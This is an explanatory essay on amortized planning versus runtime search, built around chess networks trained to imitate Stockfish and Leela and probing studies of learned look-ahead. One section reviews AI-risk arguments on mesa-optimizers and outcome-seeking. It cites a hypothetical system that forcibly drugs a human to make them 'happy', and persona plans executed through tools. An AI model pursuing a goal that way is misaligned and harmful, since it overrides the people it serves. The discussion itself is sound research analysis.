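# Learned heuristics and amortized planning as substitutes for explicit runtime search

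## Search, learned policies and three meanings of "cannot search over outcomes"

In amortized planning, a trained neural network gives, in one quick calculation, an answer that a planning program would otherwise work out step by step. Planning programs usually work by search, which means they list the available actions, work out where each would lead, score the results and take the action with the best score. Search is one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence, and the strongest chess engines still rely on it. But a network can also learn to choose good actions without searching, and engineers often prefer to use one because it is much faster.

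The difference now matters in debates about AI risk, where some people consider a system far safer if it cannot search over the outcomes of its actions. This is harder to check than it sounds, because training may store the results of a search in a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output), and may even store something like a search.

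### What a search program does

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described a program that searches by trying every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to a fixed depth. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side, or four half-moves, produces 30^4 = 810,000 lines of play. The program has to score the position at the end of each line. Shannon's sample scoring rule was deliberately crude. It gave each side nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn, and a tenth of a point for each legal move, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and then subtracted the opponent's total.

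The program then works backwards. The last half-move belongs to the opponent, who will presumably pick whatever leaves the program worst off, so each group of final positions is worth only its lowest score. One half-move earlier the choice is the program's own, and there the highest score counts. Alternating like this back to the present position gives

$$\max_{a_1}\ \min_{b_1}\ \max_{a_2}\ \min_{b_2}\ f(P)$$

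where the a's are the program's moves, the b's are the replies, and f(P) is the score of the position P at the end of the line. Shannon drew a small case with three moves and three replies to each. Once the opponent has made the best reply, the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first.

All this happens at run time, when the system is in use, and the amount of computation grows quickly. At a millionth of a second per position, 810,000 positions take less than a second. Searching one more move for each side raises the count to about a billion and the time to more than 16 minutes. Searching a whole game from the first move would mean examining some 10^120 variations. In return for this computation, the program can find good moves without advice. It will give up its queen if some line within its reach ends in checkmate, whether or not its programmer would have considered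 the sacrifice.

### What a policy network does instead

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Shannon's program is a policy in that broad sense, but the word now usually means a network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network that takes a chess position written as 77 symbols and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. The network has a fixed stack of layers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result to the next. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, uses the same number of layers for a hard position as for an easy one. The player makes the most probable legal move. Nobody wrote code to list replies or score the resulting positions.

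Networks can also learn value estimates, which predict how well things will turn out from a given situation or after a given action. To choose a move, a short program runs the network for each of the 30 or so legal moves and takes the one with the best estimate, so the player still compares options one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues describe their value-based players as using no explicit search, and most people in the field would agree, but the distinction between search and no search is less sharp than that phrase suggests.

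The simplest guess is that the layers contain learned heuristics, which are rules of thumb, learned in training, that give good moves without working out consequences. Examples are that a rook belongs on an open file and that an exposed king is a weakness. Human players use many such rules too.

### Paying for the search in advance

Shannon also considered a machine that doesn't search during play. It would hold a "dictionary" of all possible positions, each with the correct move, which a search or a chess master had supplied beforehand. He dropped the idea because the dictionary would have to cover roughly 10^43 positions. A policy network is an approximate dictionary that fits in a computer. In place of a list of entries, it has a function fitted to a sample of positions, which also produces answers for positions outside the sample.

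To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets out the general mathematics, which carries over to decisions as follows. Let s be a situation, a an action, and U the utility (the worth) of the outcome. A direct optimizer solves a new problem each time it meets a situation:

$$a^{*}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid s, a\,]$$

In words, it finds the action with the highest expected utility in that situation. An amortized optimizer has a policy π with weights θ, and the work comes earlier. Training draws many situations and adjusts θ in one of two ways. It can pull the policy's answers toward solutions that a direct optimizer has already found:

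$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}(\pi_{\theta}(s),\ a^{*}(s))\,\big]$$

Or it can do without solutions and push up the utility of whatever the policy does:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid s, \pi_{\theta}(s)\,]$$

At run time, under either recipe, the system evaluates π at s and acts on the result without using U. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it never uses the objective after training, and "semi-amortized" if it still does, typically in repeated steps. In one example with a model of images, the amortized network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

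The term "amortized" comes from work on probabilistic reasoning. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) starts from the observation that people recognize words and objects within a few hundred milliseconds, although the probability calculations that describe recognition well are slow. It proposes doing computation in advance so that later questions need less. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people reuse computation in this way. They described a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked 146 subjects whether particular officers would defect. One hard question contained an easier one as a part. Subjects' answers to the easy question predicted their answers to the hard one when the easy question came first (a correlation of 0.28), but there was no significant correlation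 when it came afterwards. In a second experiment, subjects also answered the hard question faster if they had seen the easy one first. The correlation is modest, and remembering a single answer is much simpler than learning a policy, but the subjects do seem to have reused earlier work instead of starting again.

Amortization has costs as well. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, worked with policies that control simulated bodies, and they point to an "amortization gap": the network's answer falls somewhat short of what optimizing afresh in that situation would give. In their tests this did little harm to performance. A second weakness matters more here. A directly amortized policy cannot adapt to a new objective. If someone changes the scoring rule in Shannon's program, its next move may change. If someone changes the objective after training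 a policy network, nothing happens, because the old objective survives only through its effect on the weights. (A network that takes its goal as part of the input, as a language model takes instructions, escapes this to the extent that training covered goals of that kind.)

### Why comparing outcomes looks dangerous

A system that compares outcomes takes whatever action scores best, including actions its makers never thought of. This is useful in chess, but it becomes dangerous when more actions are available and the goal is carelessly stated. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence, gives the example of a system that is supposed to make a human happy and ends up drugging the human by force. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), calls such surprises "unforeseen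 maxima". Limiting the system to writing plans for people to carry out may not help much, since *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* places the difficulty in the search for powerful plans itself. If comparing outcomes is the source of the trouble, a system that cannot compare them ought to be safer, and the 2026 essay makes roughly this exception. It attributes impressive feats either to a search for actions that fulfil desires or to imitation of skilled humans, and it holds that imitation is not ruthless by default but will never reach superintelligence by itself.

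Since 2022 alignment researchers have argued over whether amortized systems deserve a similar exception. Proponents argue that a direct optimizer given more computing time can produce behaviour unlike anything it has produced before, while an amortized system is limited by how well its network generalizes from the training data. On this view, an amortized system's behaviour in new situations should stay close to what it learned, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly. Better training should reduce that risk, provided the data contain nothing dangerous.

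The obvious reply is that "amortized" describes how a network was produced and leaves open what it computes. A feed-forward network, which computes straight from input to output without loops, might itself contain a direct optimizer if a small search is the best way to produce the answers that training rewards. The fixed number of layers limits how much search would fit, but nobody has established how much a dangerous optimizer would need or what it would have to look like. Some who make this reply add that language models imitate planning, goal-pursuing people very well, which they take as a sign that something close to search already happens inside. This inference is weak, because training on such a scale could equally have produced a vast number of heuristics that generate goal-directed behaviour without any search.

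Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had already tried to work out when training would favour internal search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. When training turns a network into an optimizer, they call that network a "mesa-optimizer".

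Their toy model measures optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of options. Training has P bits to spend. The world contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching at run time costs training f(x) bits, and whatever remains goes into tuning the network's ready-made responses, spread across all N kinds. Each situation then benefits from

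$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. One more bit of run-time search is therefore worth having as long as it costs training fewer than N bits. When situations are few, precomputed heuristics win. When they are many and varied, search wins, because a search deals only with the situation at hand. Pressure to answer quickly pushes the other way, toward heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues are open about how many simplifications the model makes. They also made a guess that has since become testable: if a plain network trained by reward could ever play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

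### Three things the phrase can mean

"Cannot search over outcomes" runs together three different statements:

- (a) No search program runs around the network.
- (b) No search-like computation happens inside the network.
- (c) The system's behaviour does not steer toward outcomes.

Each meaning requires different evidence. Reading the code is enough to settle (a). To settle (b), researchers have to read the network's internal activity and alter it to see what changes. The test for (c) is behavioural. Researchers change the circumstances and see whether the system still brings about the same result by other means.

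Suppose two chess networks run identical code, with one forward pass per move, and both play very well. In one, the middle layers work out the opponent's likely reply and later layers use it to choose the move. The other uses only an enormous collection of heuristics. Statement (a) is true of both networks, (b) is true only of the one with the heuristics, and (c) is false of both, since each keeps winning when its opponents try something new. So we cannot infer from the absence of a search program what the layers compute or whether the play drives toward checkmate.

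Shannon's dictionary is the extreme case of the gap between (b) and (c). Looking up an entry involves no hidden search, but a dictionary with correct entries would never fail to win from a winning position. Hubinger and colleagues state that a model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, because they define the term by internal structure rather than behaviour. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not optimizing for that, although the person who designed it was. By this standard the dictionary is not an optimizer either, even though it plays well.

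A network can also search internally without using the search to pick winning moves. For example, one trained to predict a beginner's moves might work out several replies and then output the beginner's blunder.

Arbital calls systems like the dictionary "pseudoconsequentialist". Choosing by consequences, as Arbital defines it, means predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions that lead to high-ranking ones, and outputting those actions. A pseudoconsequentialist system behaves in some ways as if it did all this, but has no explicit model and makes no forecasts. Natural selection is the standard example. Spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but no one in the process foresaw that they would. A program that learns to play Pong by trial and error may be similar. It may only repeat moves that won before, without representing what would happen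 if the paddle moved left, and this keeps working as long as the game stays the same.

Birth control shows where the imitation fails. Selection shaped human genes in surroundings without contraceptives, and the genes did not adjust when people began to use them. Marino and colleagues describe the same weakness in policy networks when the objective changes rather than the environment. The example also shows that (c) is a matter of degree. The dictionary works against every opponent but would be useless if the rules changed. For any learned system, it is useful to ask how large a change it can handle and still reach the same result.

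How reassuring (b) is then depends on whether a system needs search to pursue a goal consistently. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary for this, or even sufficient. If search is unnecessary, proving that a network contains none would show little about what the network will do.

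### Three ways in

Training could produce outcome-directed behaviour, with or without an internal search, by at least three routes. One is outcome training, which rewards a network for results such as a won game or a passed test. It increases utility directly and favours any computation that gets results. The 2026 essay on superintelligence classes agents trained by reward as dangerous, along with planning programs, even though a policy network trained this way may run no search program.

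Imitation training teaches a network to reproduce the outputs of another agent, such as a person or a chess engine. It looks like the safe alternative because the network only copies, but experiments have to determine what a real network learns from copying a planner. Arbital argues that an AI which imitates a human who chooses by consequences "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere." The dictionary is a counterexample, since it can hold a perfect copy of a searching player's moves without representing consequentialism. A real network has far too little room for a dictionary, so the counterexample doesn't settle what such a network learns.

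The remaining route is through simulated personas. A language model learns to continue text, much of it by or about people who want things, and it can write in the voice of a character with traits and goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system may be able to predict people well only by running something like human decision-making inside itself, including the motives. Those motives would belong to the character, and another prompt might produce a character with different ones. But if the model is connected to tools while the character is making plans, it still carries out those plans.

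## A chess network trained to copy a search engine's evaluations

One of the largest tests of imitation training has been in chess. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much of a search engine's judgement a network could learn from examples. They trained a network on move scores from Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, without showing it the many possible continuations Stockfish had searched to produce them.

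### Fifteen billion scored moves

The dataset came from 10 million games that people played on Lichess, a free chess website, in February 2023. These games contain about 530 million distinct positions. The researchers had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves, and published the collection as ChessBench. A single copy of Stockfish would need about 8,864 days, or roughly 24 years, to do this planning computation, which is completed before the network plays.

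Stockfish reports its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns a score c into a chance of winning:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn converts to 59%, and an advantage of nine pawns, the value of a queen on Shannon's scale, converts to 96%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. The researchers entered all forced mates as 100%, regardless of length, which later caused problems.

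The networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights. The largest has 16 layers.

### Three training targets

A network can copy a search engine in more than one way, and Ruoss and colleagues compared three.

The first target is the action value. The network receives a position together with one legal move and predicts the score Stockfish gave that move. It spreads its prediction over 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%, and the average of that spread is the value estimate Q. A program then picks the legal move with the highest estimate:

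$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat Q_\theta(s,a)$$

With the state value, the network receives only a position and predicts the winning chances of the side to move. The program plays each legal move on an internal board, which gives a new position T(s,a), and runs the network on that. Since it is then the opponent's turn, the program takes the move with the lowest estimate:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\min_{a}\ \hat V_\theta(T(s,a))$$

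Behavioural cloning drops the scores. The network receives a position and learns to name the move that Stockfish ranked highest. The player makes the most probable legal move, after a single forward pass:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ P_\theta(a \mid s)$$

All the headline results come from networks that learned action values, which is easy to miss because people often cite the work as proof that a single forward pass can play grandmaster chess.

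### How well the copy plays

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. Only differences between ratings have a meaning, and a difference predicts a score. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated R can expect, against an opponent rated R′, an average of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}}$$

per game. A lead of 100 points is worth 64%.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, over 174 games. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, after the highest title a human player can hold. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated 2299 over 228 games. They also ran a tournament among programs and set the rating scale so that the network was again at 2299. On that scale, the engine it had been trained to copy was rated 2711 when given 50 milliseconds per move. With a gap of 412 points, the network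 would be expected to score about 8.5% against that engine.

The network played almost 600 points better against people than against programs, and Ruoss and colleagues offer a few explanations. People resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes escape defeat. The two groups rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may no longer be comparable. Programs also punish tactical mistakes that people miss. Strong human players who reviewed the games described an aggressive style that often gave up pieces for long-term pressure, and they attributed most losses against programs to one tactical blunder per game. In one game the network's estimates favoured a rook capture that Stockfish rated as bad, but one move later the network's estimate agreed with Stockfish's. Even a shallow search with the same network could have used that later estimate when choosing the move.

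In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think that "grandmaster" overstates these networks' strength, and they prefer "master". They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from over-the-board tournaments, and that nobody has tested any of these networks in slow games, where a person has time to calculate.

The puzzle results don't depend on a pool of opponents, because each of the 10,000 Lichess puzzles has a known solution. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4%. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, solved 95.6% using search, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

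### Why memorization is not the answer

The largest network is too small to have stored Stockfish's evaluations as a table, because the training set has about 57 scored moves for every weight. The 530 million training positions are also a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^43 possible positions that Shannon estimated, and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data, so remembered starting positions could account for little more than one percentage point of the 95.4% score.

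The training curves support the same conclusion. Networks with 7 million or more weights began to memorize and got worse on fresh positions when trained on only 10,000 games, but no network did so when trained on the full 10 million.

The cloned network also seems to have learned the rules of chess. In normal play a program limits it to legal moves, but when the researchers removed that limit, it still chose a legal move in 99.5% of test positions.

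The network's ability to handle new positions in ordinary chess carries over poorly to Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order and the rules are otherwise nearly the same. The 9-million-parameter network's rating fell from 2054 against programs in ordinary chess to 1539. A search program would need little change beyond the new starting position. The researchers did not report this test for the larger networks, which might have held up better, but the drop is what one would expect of an amortized policy in situations unlike those it trained on.

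### What made a difference in training

Ruoss and colleagues tested variations of the training setup using a 9-million-parameter network and a tenth of the games. Networks trained to predict action values solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for those trained to predict state values and 65.7% for those trained by behavioural cloning.

The action-value network had more training examples than the others, because each position yields an action value for every legal move but only one state value and one best move. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that evaluations carry over to a network and choices do not. When each network trained on the same 40 million examples, the advantage of action values over state values disappeared. Their advantage over cloning the best move shrank from 492 Elo points to 252, so unequal data explains roughly half of it. For the rest, the researchers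 suspect that a best move carries less information than a score, since it doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or far worse. They expected that training a network on the engine's preferences across all moves would close most of the remaining gap, but they did not test this.

The number of layers matters for a different reason. A search goes step by step, each step using the result of the last, and a network can only do such a thing across successive layers. More layers could therefore allow a deeper search. The researchers kept the number of weights fixed and varied the depth:

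| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The gains level off near 16 layers. This is weak evidence against a search that keeps deepening, because with a fixed number of weights each added layer makes all of them narrower, and a network this small may have no capacity to spare. (The dip at four layers is odd, and a reminder that single training runs are noisy.)

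Giving Stockfish ten times as long to score each move made no difference at this size, because the bottleneck was the network rather than the quality of Stockfish's scores. The network solved 84.0% of puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% when it had half a second.

### What other engines lose without search

Another way to measure how much of a search has gone into a network is to take an engine that uses both and switch the search off. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project on the same principles. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one at a time. The network's policy suggests which moves to explore, its value estimates score the positions reached, and the engine plays the move it has explored most. The tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran included both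 engines with 400 of these explorations per move, with a comparison of values one move deep, and with the policy alone:

| Engine | With search | Values, one move deep | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 2858 | 2418 | 2292 |
| AlphaZero | 2470 | 1992 | 1777 |

Leela's Elo rating drops by 566 points when it plays by policy alone. Its expected score against Leela with search is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(566/400)), or about 4%. AlphaZero's policy would score about 2% against AlphaZero with search.

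In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network of 6.32 million weights from scratch in two and a half days and tested it with increasing amounts of search. Its rating was 1658 with the policy alone, 2456 with 100 searches per move, 2925 with 1,000, 3114 with 10,000 and 3251 with 100,000. The first 100 searches added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. Braun's scale comes from matches against an older Stockfish, so these ratings are not comparable with those in the table.

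These policies still depend on search for their training, though, because they learn to match how often the search explored each move. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the policy learns too. Each round stores some of the search's results in the weights. The engine with search still plays better than its policy alone because it runs a new search using what the policy has learned.

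### Two qualifications to "searchless"

The player that reached 2895 uses action values, so it still compares outcomes one move deep. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a search of depth 1. Strictly, then, that player runs a search program around its network, unlike the cloned policy, which compares the probabilities of moves without predicting where they lead.

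The one-move comparison adds fairly little, 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero, while full search adds more than 400 further points for each. Leela's policy alone is rated 2292, which is within the margin of error of the 2299 for DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network. Most of the strength is in the network, and someone who objects to calling the DeepMind player searchless can make that argument using Leela's policy instead.

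A second qualification is that the network sometimes fails to win games that are already won. Every forced mate is labeled 100% in the training data, however many moves it takes, so in a crushing position several moves may fall into the top bin. The network then picks among them more or less at random. In one game against a person, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three but played a move that forced mate in five. The slower mate would still win if the network followed it through, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may start on a different win each turn. The longer the game lasts, the more chances it has to make a mistake, and it sometimes draws or even loses.

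Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to help the network finish won games. If the network scores its top five moves all above 99% and Stockfish also evaluates them as winning, the player makes the one Stockfish ranks highest. A search therefore chose some of the network's moves in its games against people and programs. Because this happens only when the network already rates the game as almost certainly won, it can't explain how the network reached a winning position. It does protect the final result, especially against programs that never resign.

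The labels are partly responsible, since a dataset that scored quick mates higher would have trained the network to prefer them. But the network's play also shows that a system can pursue an outcome strongly in one part of a task and not at all in the next. Choosing moves by the network's value estimates reliably leads to winning positions, but in those positions the estimates no longer distinguish moves that finish the game from moves that make no progress.

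A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network can't detect repetitions because its input is only the current board. A smaller patch, one line of code, checks whether a move would cause the third occurrence and, if so, sets that move's score to 50%. The player still can't plan to avoid being forced into such a draw.

### Later searchless engines

The Leela Chess Zero project replied within weeks of DeepMind's first announcement. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that the project's newest network, a transformer called BT4, solved more hard puzzles with its policy alone than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network did by comparing values. The new design seems to have helped, because the project's *Transformer Progress* (2024) rates BT4's policy alone 270 points above that of its strongest older-style network.

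Monroe and Chalmers then rated a Leela transformer on DeepMind's scale by playing 1,000 games against the 270-million-parameter network. Their design, the Chessformer, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how the squares relate, because opposite corners can matter more to each other than neighbours. It rated 2347 when it chose moves in a single forward pass and 2385 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. The single pass used about a thirtieth of the computation that DeepMind's player uses per move.

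The examples also include positions where the network's judgement beats a search. In one, Leela had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. The network put 92.8% of its probability on the only move that holds the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the game as an easy win for the other side. A search can only look ahead to a limited depth, and this draw depended on the stronger side having no way to win at any depth.

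*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version with 191 million weights, rated 2374 in a single pass and 2466 when it uses values. It also learned to copy a search. Its training games came from an earlier Leela network that played against itself and searched 600 positions per move, and its policy learned the whole spread of moves the search had explored. This is close to the experiment that Ruoss and colleagues did not run. The result fits their guess that cloning did badly because it had too little information, but can't confirm it, because the network's design and the source of the games also changed.

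*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, again using one forward pass per move. Five games against one opponent are not enough to establish BT4's rating.

Two projects make it harder to say what counts as "searchless." *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network that predicts the next move together with the positions and moves likely to follow it. The network is trained partly to look ahead, though no program generates alternatives and scores them. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) describes a system that arranges positions in an abstract space with an axis for advantage. It replaces tree search with a shallow procedure that looks for moves along that axis.

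All of these networks learned from a stronger player. Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search is poor preparation for playing without one, for two reasons. The moves a search explored most are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards, and a weaker player reaches positions that the stronger one never did. They trained the released Chessformer further by having it play against itself without search, rewarding it for game results. After 2,000 training steps, their best version was 17 points stronger, with a margin of error of 8, but they warn that picking the best of many runs exaggerates the gain.

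In a comparison run, they trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest improvement in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are the most common evidence that a network "sees ahead". Since they can rise while play gets much worse, the 95.4% for DeepMind's network should be read alongside the game results.

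As of August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues still ranked Chessformer as the strongest searchless network in play between engines. The record on DeepMind's scale is 2466 for a player that compares values one move deep, and about 2390 for a single forward pass, if the gain from self-play is counted. On the same scale, Stockfish was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move, and Leela 2858 with 400 explorations. The best searchless player would score roughly 20% against Stockfish and 10% against Leela at those settings, but these estimates are loose because the ratings come from separate tournaments with only one fixed point in common. Full engines are stronger still with normal thinking time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from a public list in April 2026, but nobody has established how that list's scale relates to DeepMind's.

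The gap between single passes and explicit search grows with the length of the calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Chessformer, in single passes, on positions with a forced mate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A program that searched every line nine half-moves deep would find all of these mates.

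## Learned look-ahead in the Leela chess network

A network that finds a forced mate in a single pass might work through the moves, or it might recognize the kind of position in which a certain first move wins. Researchers can't distinguish between these from results on mating puzzles alone, so they have to examine the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the network runs. Several researchers have done this with one transformer from the Leela project, using its policy without search.

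### A policy that learned to predict a search

Search still shaped that policy, which, like other Leela policies, learned from the tree searches behind self-play games. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule by which the search decides what to explore next. For each move a in a position s, it keeps the policy's probability p_a, the number of visits so far n_a, and the average value q_a of the positions it has found beyond that move. With n for the visits to all the moves together, it then follows the move with the highest

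$$q_a + \frac{c\,p_a\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a}$$

where c grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term favours probable moves with few visits, so the search starts from the policy's suggestions and shifts toward whatever has turned out well. When it stops, training adjusts the policy to match each move's share of the visits, by minimizing

$$-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\log P_\theta(a \mid s)$$

To score well on this measure, the policy has to predict which moves a search would explore most, without running the search. A second output, the value head, learns to predict the result of the game, and both outputs share the same 15 layers. The network in these studies learned from searches run by an earlier Leela network.

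The network's design makes it unusually easy to study. Each of the 64 squares has its own list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads that move information between squares, and each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much each square takes from every other. The network scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so information about a move tends to be stored on those two squares.

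### Puzzles that rules of thumb get wrong

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, wanted positions that simple heuristics would get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed every one in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the winning side's moves more than a 10% chance. They also required the large network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small one to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

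In 83% of these, up from 47% before filtering, the first move and the reply land on the same square, typically because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results therefore apply to sharp tactical positions, especially sacrifices. Most of the measured effects are weaker in the remaining 17%.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, which is the third move, since these studies count each side's move separately.

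### Overwriting one square at a time

Activation patching tests whether one part of a network's internal state affects its output. The researchers run the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one. They then rerun the original position, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered run, and let the remaining layers finish. If the probability the network assigns to its original move drops sharply, the replaced activations held information on which that move depended.

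Jenner and colleagues generated hundreds of small changes per position, such as adding a pawn or shifting a piece. They kept those that cut the large network's probability for the best move to below 10% while barely affecting the small network's output. This excluded obvious changes, such as adding a pawn that attacks the landing square, which would have affected both networks.

In the knight puzzle, the two inputs differ only at h6, and whatever stands there determines how far up the board a rook on h4 can attack. As expected, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, it is g6, where the network reads off the knight's move. Information about h6 seems to reach the decision through the rook's future square.

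The same sequence appears in the averages. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

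The opponent's reply has no comparable effect, which is odd if the network is following a line of play. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best answer doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Heads that connect later moves to earlier ones

When the researchers patched attention heads instead of squares, head 12 in layer 12 stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time". The network has about 1.5 million such weights, but setting this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles (a drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% to 18%). Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had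 a smaller effect.

The researchers also found other heads whose weights follow the way a piece moves, 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether these heads help work out the consequences of a future move, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in heads for the piece that makes the move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking the rook heads at h4 but leaving the link back to d4 open so that the rook move itself stays visible. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

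### Reading the follow-up with a probe

Patching shows that a square matters, but not what its numbers represent. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. Theirs takes the first move's landing square t₁ and gives each square y a probability of being the third move's landing square t₃:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

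Here h_y is the list of numbers on square y, U and V are matrices learned from examples, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because each score multiplies the numbers on one square by those on another, as an attention head does. A second probe then finds the square the piece comes from. In the knight puzzle, the right answer is h4 for the first probe and d4 for the second.

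On puzzles held back from its training, the probe was 92% accurate using the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. That control is fairly easy to beat, though, because a network that had learned a lot about chess but never looked ahead would also have useful features, and a probe might piece together the follow-up move from those. The case for look-ahead rests on the probe result together with the finding that interfering with the activations in the same place damages the network's choice of move.

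### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes the opponent's moves, so the common summary that Leela looks seven moves ahead covers only four of the player's own moves. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because patching has a small effect and a probe does only slightly better than it does on a random network.

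The results for the fifth move are clearer but depend heavily on the type of position. The move's landing square matters a lot when the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the player then strikes elsewhere, but it hardly matters when the fifth move recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. The head that links g6 and h4 also carries information from the fifth move back to the first in lines with the same pattern of captures. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism that works at several distances. However, this head matters more when checkmate is near, while another head in the same layer contributes more in other positions.

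Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares alternative lines. Of about 4 million puzzles, some 600 had two good first moves that each had a probability of at least 30% and led to nearly forced continuations on different squares. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

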